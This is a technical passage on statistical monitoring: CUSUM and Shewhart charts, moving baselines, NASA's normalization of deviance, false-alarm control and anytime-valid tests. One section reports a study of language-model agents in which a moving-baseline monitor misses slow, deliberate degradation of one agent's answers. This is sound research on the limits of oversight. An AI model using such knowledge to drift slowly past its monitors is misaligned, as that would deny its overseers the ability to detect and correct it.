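An error in the baseline affects a CUSUM more than a Shewhart chart, because the CUSUM adds the error to its total at every reading. The mean of 16 readings is typically off by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the true mean is that much higher than the estimate, the average time between false alarms falls from 370 readings to 281 for the Shewhart chart, but from 465 to about 140 for the CUSUM. The 15 to 20 readings that Wheeler considers enough for fairly firm limits are therefore too few for a CUSUM.

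Underestimating the standard deviation also raises the false-alarm rate. The textbook chapter simulates a common way to estimate it from 25 samples of four or five readings. One estimate in ten is more than 10% too low, and a 10% underestimate would more than double the CUSUM's false-alarm rate. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026), which concerns short production runs, recommends at least 100 baseline samples if the false-alarm rate has to be reliable. With 25 samples, its chart averages between 24 and 31 readings before a false alarm, against a target of 30.

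Many processes cannot supply so much data before monitoring starts. In 1987, Douglas Hawkins proposed a self-starting CUSUM, which estimates the mean and standard deviation from all the readings so far and updates them after each new one. It compares reading *n* with the mean and standard deviation of the previous *n* − 1 readings:

$$T_n = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\;\frac{x_n - \bar{x}_{n-1}}{s_{n-1}}.$$

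The square root allows for the uncertainty in the estimated mean. For normally distributed readings, $T_n$ follows Student's *t* distribution, so the monitor can convert it into a value that behaves exactly like a standardised reading from a process with a known baseline. These values go into an ordinary CUSUM. Hawkins (2019) explains in *CUSUM ARL* that the chart can start after only three warm-up readings and that its average time between false alarms is the same as if the baseline were known.

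Early in the chart's life, however, a real change can shift the baseline before the total reaches its limit. Suppose visits rise by one standard deviation after only ten days of data. The first high reading is one standard deviation above the mean of the earlier readings, but by the eleventh, the mean has moved halfway to the new level. From then on, the allowance cancels the remaining difference. On average, the total peaks at about 2.2 standard deviations, less than half the alarm limit. If the rise came after 100 days of ordinary data, the eleventh high reading would still be 0.91 standard deviations above the mean, and the chart would almost certainly raise an alarm. A self-starting chart therefore suits a process that is likely to run well for a while at first.

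When the spread is the only unknown, users can avoid estimating it. *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017) describes a chart that replaces each reading with a score based on how its size ranks among the readings so far. The chart keeps its intended false-alarm rate without any baseline data, and for normally distributed readings it performs about as well as a CUSUM that uses the true standard deviation.

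### When the size of the shift is unknown

An ordinary CUSUM works best for the shift that its allowance was designed for. Adaptive CUSUMs estimate the size of the shift as they go and adjust the allowance to match. In a version that Ross Sparks proposed in 2000, an EWMA of recent readings provides the estimate:

$$\delta_t = \max\left(w\,y_{t-1} + (1-w)\,\delta_{t-1},\; \delta_{\min}\right).$$

The allowance is then half of $\delta_t$, and a further adjustment keeps the alarm limit constant. The minimum, often 0.5 or 1 standard deviation, stops the allowance from shrinking to zero during quiet periods. Giovanna Capizzi and Guido Masarotto adapted the EWMA chart in a similar way in 2003. Their chart gives a new reading more weight when it is far from the current average, so it reacts to a large jump almost like a Shewhart chart.

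Xie and colleagues use a sliding window to estimate the level the process may have changed to. The baseline stays fixed, so this is not a moving baseline. If the change lasts, the estimate improves and the evidence for an alarm gets stronger.

Parakulum and Li (2025), in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data*, estimate the shift from the readings since the cumulative total was last at zero. They tested their chart on maintenance records for escalators in Hong Kong, which gave the time between faults and the time to repair each one. The first 100 pairs of times served as the baseline and the other 145 as the test. Both their CUSUM chart and an existing Shewhart chart had limits that would give a false alarm about once every 50 readings.

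The CUSUM raised an alarm at the ninth reading, but the Shewhart chart raised none until the 92nd, when a single repair took unusually long. On the common scale Parakulum and Li used, eight of the first nine readings were below their expected values, but none was extreme enough to trigger the Shewhart chart.

An alarm at the ninth reading is weak evidence by itself, since a chart with this setting has roughly a one-in-six chance of a false alarm by then. The evidence was stronger by the sixteenth reading, when the CUSUM had passed a level it would reach only about once in 3,000 readings if nothing had changed. The Shewhart alarm, by contrast, came later than a typical false alarm would have. But nobody had an independent record of whether the escalators had deteriorated, and a poorly fitted baseline could also have raised the CUSUM.

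In simulations, where the changes were known, the adaptive CUSUM usually detected them much faster than the Shewhart chart. In one typical setting, when both average times fell by half, the adaptive CUSUM took 23 time units to raise an alarm and the Shewhart chart took 99, with false alarms about every 200 time units. The Shewhart chart was slightly faster for some very large changes.

### When legitimate change adds up

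The escalator alarm reflected both a bad change, more frequent faults, and a good one, shorter repairs. A CUSUM adds up any lasting departure from its reference, good or bad, which is the main objection to using one where normal levels move. If a town grows and the emergency department's average settles at 214 visits a day, the CUSUM total reaches its limit in about ten days. Even an average of 207, which might make no practical difference to the staff, would trigger an alarm about every 38 days.

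Resetting the total to zero is enough only if the process has returned to its old level, for example because engineers have repaired a fault. They cannot be sure at first that the repair worked, so in 1982 James Lucas and Ronald Crosier suggested restarting the total at half the alarm limit. If a shift of one standard deviation remains, this head start shortens the average wait for a new alarm from 10.4 readings to 6.4. It also shortens the average time between false alarms, but only from 465 readings to 430.

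If the new level is permanent, staff also need to change the reference. If they reset the total but leave the reference at 200, an average of 214 visits will keep setting off an alarm about every ten days. Regier's questions apply to a new reference as they do to new Shewhart limits. But staff should wait until they have enough readings before they set the new reference. In the ten-day example, the estimate at the time of the alarm was 223, about a third of a standard deviation too high. An error that large could hide a later rise or set off false alarms about a fall. A self-starting chart can resume sooner, but after every restart it needs new warm-up readings and is again easily misled by an early change.

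Resetting is not enough if the normal level keeps moving. In a department where the daily average rises by 14 visits each year, it moves half a standard deviation away from a new reference within six months. If the winter average is 260, a CUSUM that still used the summer reference of 200 would raise an alarm within two days. It is better to predict the season and the trend and apply the CUSUM to the residuals, much as the heart-surgery chart adjusts for each patient's risk. A reference calculated from a sliding window would also keep up, but slow deterioration could shift the reference too, and the chart could miss it.

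Resetting the total on a fixed schedule is worse than leaving it alone. After a one-standard-deviation rise, the total takes ten days on average to reach its limit, so a department that cleared it every Monday would often erase the evidence before then. Staff also lose evidence when they clear an alarm they cannot explain.

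## Does a moving baseline hide slow deterioration?

A department that clears its CUSUM every Monday discards a week's evidence at a time. A sliding window discards its oldest reading whenever a new one arrives, so it gradually loses the record of what used to be normal. This does no harm if the new level is harmless, but if the level has moved because something is getting worse, the limits move with it and the alarms stop.

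### A sudden change that lasts

Suppose a monitor sets its limits *k* standard deviations either side of the mean of the last *w* readings. If the level jumps by δ and stays there, then after *w* more readings the window contains only readings from after the jump. Helm and colleagues prove that from then on, the chance of an alarm is exactly what it was before the jump.

The proof is short. The monitor raises an alarm when

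$$\frac{|x_t - \bar{x}_t|}{s_t} > k.$$

Each reading after the jump is an ordinary reading plus δ. Once the window holds only such readings, its mean is also higher by δ, so the difference in the numerator is the same as before. Adding a constant to every reading doesn't change their spread, so the denominator is the same too. The baseline has then fully absorbed the jump, and the ratio behaves as it did before, whatever the size of δ.

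The proof assumes that the readings are independent and that only their level changes. A change in spread would also cancel out, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. A change in the shape of the distribution, such as more frequent extreme values, could permanently alter the alarm rate.

The monitor can therefore detect the jump only during the first *w* readings after it, and in practice the useful period is much shorter. The first high readings raise the window's standard deviation as well as its mean, as they did in the fever clinic. If a fraction *p* of the window dates from after a very large jump, the newest reading is about

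$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

estimated standard deviations above the window's mean. At *p* = 1/10 this equals 3. A chart with limits at three standard deviations thus stops signalling once about a tenth of the window is new, which takes 20 readings with a window of 200 and three with a window of 28. Helm and colleagues' own approximation leaves out this widening of the limits, so it makes a large jump look detectable for longer than it is.

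Suppose visits to the example emergency department jump from 200 to 242 a day and stay there, and the department uses a 28-day window. The chance of an alarm is about 50% on the first day, 15% on the third and 1% on the seventh. On a fixed chart it would stay at 50%. One alarm is enough if somebody finds the cause. Absorption is harmful when nobody investigates, or when they investigate and find nothing, because further alarms soon become unlikely.

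### A steady rise

With gradual deterioration there may be no first day on which a reading stands out. Take the simplest case, in which readings rise by β at each step and have no random variation. The window's mean lags (*w* + 1)/2 steps behind, so the newest reading is β(*w* + 1)/2 above it. The standard deviation of *w* evenly spaced readings is β√(*w*(*w* + 1)/12). Dividing the first by the second gives

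$$\frac{\beta(w+1)/2}{\beta\sqrt{w(w+1)/12}} = \sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{w}} \approx 1.73\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{w}}.$$

The slope β cancels out because a steeper rise puts the newest reading further above the mean but widens the estimated spread in the same proportion. The newest reading is 1.74 standard deviations above the mean for a window of 200 readings, 1.85 for a window of seven, and only 2.78 even with the two-day guard band of EARS C2. A limit at three standard deviations is therefore never crossed in these cases, however long the readings keep rising. A steep rise can trigger alarms at the start, while most of the window is still flat, but these stop once about 31% of the window lies on the slope.

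Real readings also vary at random. Suppose this variation has standard deviation σ, the level rises by 0.01σ per reading, and the window holds 200 readings. The newest reading is then on average 1.005σ above the window's mean. The rise also inflates the window's estimated standard deviation from σ to 1.155σ, so the gap is only about 0.9 estimated standard deviations. The gap stays that size while the level climbs by 10σ over 1,000 readings.

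The table gives the expected number of alarms per 1,000 readings for several slopes, once the drift has filled the whole window. The figures are for a window of 200 readings, limits at three standard deviations, and independent, normally distributed variation.

| Rise per reading | Total rise in 1,000 readings | Alarms in 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 |
| 0.001σ | 1σ | 3 |
| 0.005σ | 5σ | 5 |
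| 0.01σ | 10σ | 7 |
| 0.03σ | 30σ | 1 |
| 0.05σ | 50σ | Almost none |

Seven alarms is about the most any slope can produce. Beyond that point, a steeper rise produces fewer alarms, and eventually fewer than if nothing had changed. Someone counting the alarms might notice seven instead of the expected three, but each one would look like an ordinary false alarm. A fixed chart would probably signal within the first 100 readings of the 0.01σ rise, before the level had moved by one standard deviation.

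Suppose the emergency department's daily average grows by one patient a day for 60 days, from 200 to 260. Over those 60 days, the upper limit based on a 28-day window rises from 242 to about 294, and the department should expect less than one alarm.

Microsoft tells customers of its monitoring software about this problem in *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds*. It calculates the thresholds from the last ten days of data and says they suit large deviations but will probably not respond to slow changes.

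### Agents that learn from one another

Helm and colleagues encountered both sides of the problem in their simulations. Five AI agents, each a language model with a searchable memory, had to answer 50 questions. The answers to ten of the questions changed from time to time, and the rest stayed fixed. Each agent began with a different share of the answers and learned the rest by questioning the others. To monitor the group, the researchers asked every agent the questions at each step, measured how far the answers differed between agents and between steps, and combined those differences into a single number.

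The agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance, while those that updated their memories did much better. A monitor that treated all change as a fault would have raised false alarms about the more accurate agents.

The fixed chart's limits were based on steps 100 to 300. As the agents kept learning, the monitored value drifted below the baseline and repeatedly crossed the lower limit. A moving chart with a 200-step window raised few alarms over the same run.

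In other runs, one agent's answers became unreliable from step 400, either over ten steps or over 800. The moving chart signalled several times in a row during the ten-step change. During the 800-step change, its limits rose with the readings, which stayed mostly inside them. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the abrupt change but partly recovered. After the gradual change, which set off fewer signals, it sank slowly and settled at a lower level. The change was deliberate in these runs, but the chart has the same weakness when a slow change is accidental.

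These were individual runs with a real language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. To estimate how often alarms occur, Helm and colleagues needed 100 runs each with no change, a change spread over 100 steps and a change spread over 800 steps. Using GPT-4o mini for all of them would have cost too much, so they replaced it with a simple stand-in that usually repeats a stored answer if the agent has one and otherwise replies "I don't know". Slower change produced fewer alarms at every limit they tried. With limits at five standard deviations, the 800-step change was almost indistinguishable from no change.

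The stand-in closely matched the language model's accuracy in a direct comparison, but the 100-run results are better evidence about how answers spread through a network than about how language models behave. The same caution applies to larger simulations of up to 100,000 agents, which also used a stand-in. In one set of these simulations, a gradual change raised the alarm rate to 1.4–1.8 times the rate in matched runs without the change. The difference was statistically significant across 30 pairs of runs, but a person watching one chart would hardly have noticed it.

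None of this tested a live monitor, because the researchers calculated each step's number from the entire run, including later steps.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Helm and colleagues prove that a moving baseline absorbs a lasting shift. Under further assumptions, they also prove that a slow enough change can move the group's behaviour by a limited amount while the alarm rate stays as close as one likes to the ordinary false-alarm rate. These assumptions concern how strongly one agent's behaviour affects the monitored number, and the researchers do not derive them from the simulations. For fixed charts, they prove that a legitimate change larger than the distance to the limit triggers alarms at most readings. They acknowledge that the theorems require independent readings, which their simulations do not produce.

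Their broader claim, that no monitor can both accept legitimate change and detect every harmful change, is a conjecture, but it is hard to dispute for a monitor that tracks only one number. If harmful drift and harmless learning produce the same sequence of readings, any rule must treat them the same way.

The conjecture is less certain for a monitor with more information. In the simulation, a test on the 40 questions with fixed answers would have helped to distinguish learning from unreliability, because learning improves those answers and the unreliable agent made them worse. Predictive baselines also rely on information about causes. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist even for monitors that can inspect an agent's memory or internal workings, but they leave the question open.

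### A CUSUM with a moving reference

A CUSUM chart with a fixed reference detects slow rises, whether harmful or legitimate. If the reference comes from a sliding window, it rises with the data, which shrinks the deviations that the chart adds up.

After a sudden rise of one standard deviation, the new readings' average deviation from the window's mean falls steadily from 1 to 0 standard deviations as they fill the window. With the usual allowance of 0.5, the CUSUM total grows only during the first half of that time and gains roughly *w*/8 standard deviations, where *w* is the number of readings in the window. For a window of 28 the gain is 3.5, short of the usual alarm limit of 5. It reaches 25 for a window of 200, so the CUSUM would almost certainly signal before the window's mean had fully adjusted to the rise.

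A CUSUM can also detect much slower steady rises than a moving Shewhart chart can, but some are still too slow for it. In the example with a slope of 0.01σ and a window of 200, the average deviation is 0.87, which exceeds the allowance, so the chart would signal about every 13 readings. If the slope is ten times gentler, the deviation is only 0.1, which is less than the allowance. The chart would then signal about every 350 readings, compared with 465 if nothing were changing, and after 10,000 readings the level would be ten standard deviations higher. Helm and colleagues suggest running both charts, since one may detect a change that the other misses.

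### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to add a fixed outer limit alongside the moving one. *Static thresholds for anomaly detection*, from the monitoring company Dynatrace, gives the example of a program whose memory use grows slowly over 30 days. An adaptive threshold rises with it and raises no alarm, but a fixed limit of 40 megabytes triggers one.

An outer limit gives a late warning. If it is set six standard deviations above the original mean, the 0.01σ rise would take about 400 readings to trigger it. Setting the limit also requires knowing which level is dangerous, which for a tank or a computer's memory depends on its capacity. Nobody could say in advance which level would be dangerous for the number that summarised the five agents' answers, so an outer limit on such a measure would be a guess.

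A second, slower chart works without this knowledge. Suppose the monitor runs two windows, one of 200 readings and one of 2,000. Early in the 0.01σ rise, most of the long window still consists of readings from before it. After 300 readings, about one reading in five triggers an alarm on the slow chart. But the slow chart's baseline also moves, and after 1,000 readings its chance of an alarm is back below 1%. Staff therefore have to act while it is signalling. The slow chart also needs ten times as much history, and after a large legitimate jump it would keep signalling for about 200 readings instead of 20. RAMMIE uses such a pair, with baselines of two years and two weeks.

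The slow chart can also monitor the baseline itself. If staff plot the mean of each successive block of 200 readings, random variation gives those means a standard deviation of only about 0.07σ. A rise of 0.001σ per reading, which the moving Shewhart chart can barely detect, adds 0.2σ from one block to the next and 1σ after five blocks. The plot shows clearly that the baseline has moved but not why, so staff have to find an explanation for legitimate movements too.

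The third option is to control which data enter the baseline. Microsoft found that long service outages could distort its learned thresholds for a long time afterwards. According to Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022), its software has detected prolonged outages and excluded them from the calculation since August 2022. This helps only with faults the software detects, and it is likely to miss slow deterioration.

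A stricter approach is to use a protected reference sample. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (Ross, 2026) fixes the description of normal behaviour before monitoring starts and never updates it, so that new readings cannot redefine what counts as in control. The method then calculates the probability that the process is currently in control, given all the readings so far. If a hospital's results deteriorate and later recover, the probability falls and rises again, with no need to stop or restart the chart.

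For a process that is bound to drift, Ross tracks the changing level and calculates the probability that it is within a range users have declared acceptable. The emergency department might accept any average up to 230 visits a day and raise an alarm once it is 90% likely that the true average is higher. A slow rise from 200 to 220 would then not trigger an alarm, but a rise to 240 would, however slow it was.

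The drawback is that people must choose the acceptable range, and the results depend heavily on the reference sample. A short sample leaves the normal level uncertain. Ross carries that uncertainty through the calculation instead of treating the estimate as exact, which makes small changes harder to confirm. If a fault was already present when staff collected the sample, the monitor will treat the fault as normal. Even a good sample becomes outdated, and someone eventually has to decide whether to replace it.

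The last remedy is to let the baseline move only with human approval. The rules from Regier and the NHS serve this purpose, but they take staff time. Staff can also approve a large shift in small steps if they compare each proposed baseline only with the previous one. If the average rises by 0.3 standard deviations a month and they approve each change, the baseline will have moved by 3.6 standard deviations after a year. They therefore need to compare each proposal with the original baseline as well.

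Approvals also accumulate. When the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003, NASA listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, agreeing to fly without redesigning or replacing them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), more than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

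### Normalization of deviance at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can shift its own baseline in this way. Her account of the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015; first published 1996), made the term "normalization of deviance" widely known. The term describes how people come to treat a departure from the expected standard as normal after they judge it tolerable and see no harm follow.

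In Challenger's case, the departure was damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the seals. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, responded to such damage by increasing the amount they considered acceptable.

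By 1984 Thiokol and NASA had a numerical justification for accepting O-ring erosion. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. In April 1985 a primary ring in another type of joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas reached the backup ring. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for every flight that followed. He told the Challenger commission that the reviews asked whether the latest observation was within "our experience base". Hotz, a member of the commission, said to him that "as the experience went up, your criteria for, say, flight went up too", and Mulloy agreed.

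Columbia's history was similar. The original specification prohibited the external fuel tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle, yet pieces of its insulating foam came off on at least 65 flights. NASA classed a problem as "in family" if it had met, analysed and understood it before, and even performance outside the limits could count as in family with specific approval. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how NASA went from treating foam loss as a serious threat to treating it as an in-family maintenance matter. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return.

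The process closely resembled a moving baseline in one respect. Reviewers compared each flight with what recent flights had survived instead of with the original requirement, so every safe return widened the range of acceptable damage. Vaughan adds in *System Effects* that the warnings were hard to interpret as they arrived. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some incidents were so unusual that engineers did not expect a repeat, and others became so frequent that they seemed normal. People had to approve every launch in a formal four-level review, but Vaughan concludes that the review ratified the pattern because the senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their information.

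The analogy fails in other ways. A sliding window drops old readings automatically, but NASA's engineers kept the old records and argued for each decision, sometimes using laboratory tests. A window also returns to its original strictness after *w* good readings, whereas Vaughan describes how each accepted risk set a precedent that made the next harder to refuse. A different window length would not have changed the causes she gives for the pattern's persistence, which were pressure to keep to the launch schedule and an organisation that obscured the seriousness of problems from those responsible for oversight.

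The O-ring measurements did not rise steadily either. In the type of joint that later failed on Challenger, the deepest erosion on any booster that NASA recovered remained the 0.053 inches found after the second flight. The tolerance for erosion grew more than its depth did. A fixed limit at the original requirement of no erosion would have raised an alarm after the second flight, but a chart of erosion depth with limits based on later flights would not have missed a trend, because there was none.

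The evidence for Vaughan's explanation has its own limits. The Columbia board endorsed it, but *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the endorsement is not independent evidence. Both cases also became famous because they ended in disaster. Engineers often relax overcautious limits as they learn more about a machine, and nobody investigates those cases.

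In one respect, a moving baseline would have done better than the managers did before Challenger's last launch. The booster joint temperatures in the commission's records averaged 70 °F over the 24 earlier flights, with a standard deviation of about 7 and a minimum of 53. All four flights at 63 °F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 °F or above. On the morning of the last launch the joints were at 31 °F, more than five standard deviations below the mean. A control chart of joint temperature would have signalled whether its limits came from all the earlier flights or only the last seven. The night before the launch, managers had looked at temperature only for the flights with damage and saw no pattern among them.

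## Can a promised false-alarm rate be kept?

A joint temperature more than five standard deviations below the mean would cross almost any control limit. Most readings that raise alarms are much closer to the limit, so the people who respond need to know how often a harmless reading would also cross it. For normally distributed readings and a limit three standard deviations above the mean, the usual answer is 0.135%, or about one day in 741 with one reading a day. This calculation assumes that the true mean and standard deviation are known.

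### Limits from a small sample

A seven-day window, such as the one in EARS, gives only estimates. Let $\bar{x}$ and *s* be the mean and standard deviation of seven independent, normally distributed readings whose true standard deviation is σ. The next reading *x* has variance σ², and the window's mean has variance σ²/7, so the gap between them has variance 8σ²/7. Because *s* is also an estimate, the ratio

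$$T = \frac{x-\bar{x}}{s\sqrt{8/7}}$$

follows Student's *t* distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution does. An alarm occurs when *x* exceeds $\bar{x} + 3s$, which is the same as

$$T > \frac{3}{\sqrt{8/7}} \approx 2.81, \qquad P(T > 2.81) \approx 0.015.$$

The chance of a false alarm is therefore about 1.5% a day, or one day in 65, which is more than 11 times the nominal rate. A guard band doesn't change this, because the window still holds seven readings. A 28-day window lowers the chance to about 0.33% a day.

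To bring the seven-day rate down to 0.135%, the limit would have to be 5.2 estimated standard deviations above the mean. In the fever clinic, that would raise the limit on day 10 from 15.2 to 18.4 patients, and the count of 16 would no longer raise an alarm. Correcting the rate this way makes the chart less sensitive, and only a longer window reduces both problems.

Fixed limits are subject to the same uncertainty. A sliding window produces new errors every day, which partly average out, but a fixed chart keeps whatever error its baseline contained. A standard deviation estimated from 20 readings is often off by 15%. If it is 15% too low, limits meant to be at three standard deviations are really at 2.55, and false alarms come every 93 readings on average. If it is 15% too high, they come about every 1,800. The average of the two is roughly 940, well above the intended 370, even though the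 first chart gives four times as many false alarms as it should.

*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) describes simulations by Charles Quesenberry in which early false alarms became more likely even where the average run length increased. Quesenberry recommended at least 300 baseline readings for permanent limits on single readings, far more than the 15 to 20 that Wheeler considers enough for fairly firm limits. A later correction by Willem Albers and Wilbert Kallenberg reduced the number needed to about 40 in the setting they studied.

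Such corrections usually widen the limits. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) does this for a chart of a process's spread, choosing limits that allow a 25% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 samples. The paper still recommends at least 100 baseline samples, because smaller baselines require wider limits, which slow the detection of real changes.

### When readings resemble one another

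Wheeler's preferred measure of spread, the average change from one reading to the next, protects a baseline against a sudden jump. It works badly if neighbouring readings are similar. When successive readings have a correlation of ρ, the method estimates the standard deviation as roughly

$$\hat{\sigma} \approx \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the estimated standard deviation is 29% too low. Limits set at three estimated standard deviations are then only 2.1 true standard deviations from the mean, and about one ordinary reading in 29 falls outside them. With a correlation of 0.8, about one in six does.

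Using the ordinary standard deviation of a long baseline avoids this error, but the false alarms still come in clusters. A reading just above the limit is likely to be followed by another high one, so staff may see three alarms in a row and take the later ones as confirmation of the first.

Charts of prediction errors, such as those Larsen and colleagues describe, avoid this dependence if the prediction model is right, but they can be slower to detect a lasting shift.

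### Many charts at once

A rate that is tolerable for one chart can be intolerable for a system. Bzik considers a sensor that takes a reading every four minutes, or 360 a day. With limits at three standard deviations, the chance of a day without a false alarm is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{370}\right)^{360} \approx 0.38.$$

The chance of three or more false alarms in a day is about 7.5%. A factory that measures 40 properties of each of nine daily batches also makes 360 comparisons, and has the same chance if the properties vary independently. If they are correlated, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but one unusual batch can push several charts over their limits at once.

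The factory would need limits at about 3.8 standard deviations to have a 95% chance of a day without false alarms. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation in a single property would then take about 390 readings on average instead of 44. That is just over a day for the sensor, but about six weeks for a property measured nine times a day.

### What an average run length leaves out

Even with exact limits and independent readings, an average run length guarantees little about any one wait for a false alarm, because the waits vary so widely. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) proves for one type of chart that, once the baseline is fixed, the wait follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is almost as large as its mean.

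Other monitors can have the same average and behave much worse. If a monitor gives its first false alarm at reading 1 half the time and at reading 739 the other half, that alarm also comes at reading 370 on average. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) calls such false alarms front-loaded and adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by any fixed time.

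Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2019), in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection*, propose two stricter criteria. One limits the chance of any false alarm during a period of *N* readings. If *T* is the time of the first alarm and no change has occurred, the requirement is

$$P(T \le N) \le \alpha.$$

A long average run length can still leave a high chance of a false alarm within a year. A monitor with one reading a day and an average run length of 370 days has a 63% chance. Cutting that to 10% would require an average run length of about 3,460 days, or nine and a half years.

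A monitor could meet this criterion and still concentrate its false alarms in the first few weeks. In one simulation by Kuhn and colleagues, a constant threshold gave too many false alarms at the start, when there were few readings to test, and too few later. Their other criterion therefore limits the chance of a false alarm at each reading, given that none has occurred so far:

$$P(T = n \mid T > n-1) \le \tilde{\alpha}.$$

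To achieve this, the threshold has to vary with the amount of data. To spread a 10% risk evenly over a year, the permitted chance of a false alarm would start at 0.027% on the first day and rise to 0.030% on the last, because the monitor reaches later days only if it has not yet raised an alarm. Kuhn and colleagues give approximate formulas for such thresholds and tested them on normally distributed data. They recommend first transforming dependent readings into independent values.

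### Thresholds that enforce an alarm rate

All of these criteria apply to a process that has not changed. Another kind of rule keeps the alarm rate fixed whatever the process does. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced it for predictions. A model gives a range that should contain the next value, say, 90% of the time. The rule widens later ranges when the value falls outside and narrows them slightly when it falls inside.

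The self-adjusting alarm threshold in *The Price of Self-Calibration* follows the same idea. Let $a_t$ be 1 if reading *t* raises an alarm and 0 if it does not, let α be the target rate and η the step size. The threshold *q* changes by

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(a_t - \alpha).$$

With a target of 1% and a step of 14 visits, the emergency department would raise its threshold by 13.86 visits after each alarm and lower it by 0.14 after each day without one.

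Adding up these changes over *T* readings and dividing by η*T* gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t - \alpha = \frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta T}.$$

The left side is the gap between the actual alarm rate and the target. Suppose all readings lie between 0 and *B*, and the threshold starts in that range. If the threshold rises above *B*, no reading can raise an alarm, so it falls again. If it drops below 0, every reading raises an alarm, so it rises. The threshold therefore stays within *B* + η of its starting value, and the gap is at most (*B* + η)/(η*T*), which shrinks to zero as *T* grows.

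The proof does not require independent or normally distributed readings, or even a stable process. But the guarantee can take a long time to become useful. For a 10% target and the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, their version of the bound is 181/*T* after *T* readings, so it takes about 18,100 readings to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the threshold fluctuate more.

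In practice the rule can do much better than its bound. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured the error rate over two-year periods. The adaptive ranges stayed close to the 10% target throughout. Ranges without the adjustment missed it by a wide margin for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

The same robustness is a weakness in a safety monitor. The equation above also shows that the number of alarms beyond the target equals the total rise in the threshold divided by the step size. If the department's average climbs from 200 visits a day to 340, the threshold rises by about 140, which takes about 10 extra alarms. A climb over 1,000 days produces about 20 alarms instead of 10. A climb over 10,000 days produces about 110 instead of 100, a difference nobody would notice. Once the climb stops, the alarm rate returns to 1% even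 though the department is 70% busier.

The rule does not use labels showing which readings were dangerous, so it controls the overall alarm rate rather than the false-alarm rate. If nothing goes wrong for a year, it lowers the threshold until alarms occur on about 1% of days, and all of those alarms are false.

### Tests that stay valid at every moment

The rise in the threshold is evidence of a change. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) points out that rules like the one from Gibbs and Candès add up the same deviations as a statistical test does. The adaptive rule uses the total to move the threshold, while the test uses it to decide whether to raise an alarm.

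A conventional test is designed for a single look at the data, so a monitor that repeats it after every reading will eventually give a false alarm. Always-valid tests allow for any number of looks. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor as one whose probability of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below a chosen level, however long it runs. A Shewhart chart with fixed limits cannot meet this standard for normally distributed readings, because an ordinary reading will eventually cross a limit.

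The easiest way to understand these tests is as a series of bets. Suppose a hospital accepts an error rate of up to 10% from a diagnostic model. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets before each diagnosis that the model is doing worse than that. If $z_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct diagnosis, ε is the acceptable error rate and $\lambda_i$ sets the size of the bet, the gambler's wealth after *t* diagnoses is

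$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

With λ = 2, each error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.8 and each correct diagnosis multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. At a lower error rate, the gambler loses money on average.

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm. If δ is 10%, the gambler has to reach 10 units. A gambler who starts with one unit and plays games that are fair at best has at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching 10 units, because a higher chance would raise the average wealth above one. This limit holds however long the gambler plays and whenever the hospital looks at the results.

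If the error rate is 30% from the start, the wealth typically reaches 10 after about 15 diagnoses. A long good period delays detection. After 100 diagnoses at a 10% error rate, a gambler who always bets with λ = 2 typically has about 1/18,000 of a unit left. If the error rate then rises to 30%, the alarm takes about 80 more diagnoses to sound.

Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by betting nothing while the observed error rate is at or below the acceptable level. They can also discard old data with a sliding window, which speeds up detection but makes false alarms more likely if the recent data are misleading. A CUSUM avoids the problem by not letting its statistic fall below zero, but this amounts to restarting the bet. Each restart is another opportunity for a false alarm, and *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not automatically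 hold across restarts. The user has to divide the permitted risk among the restarts.

### Always-valid monitors for deployed models

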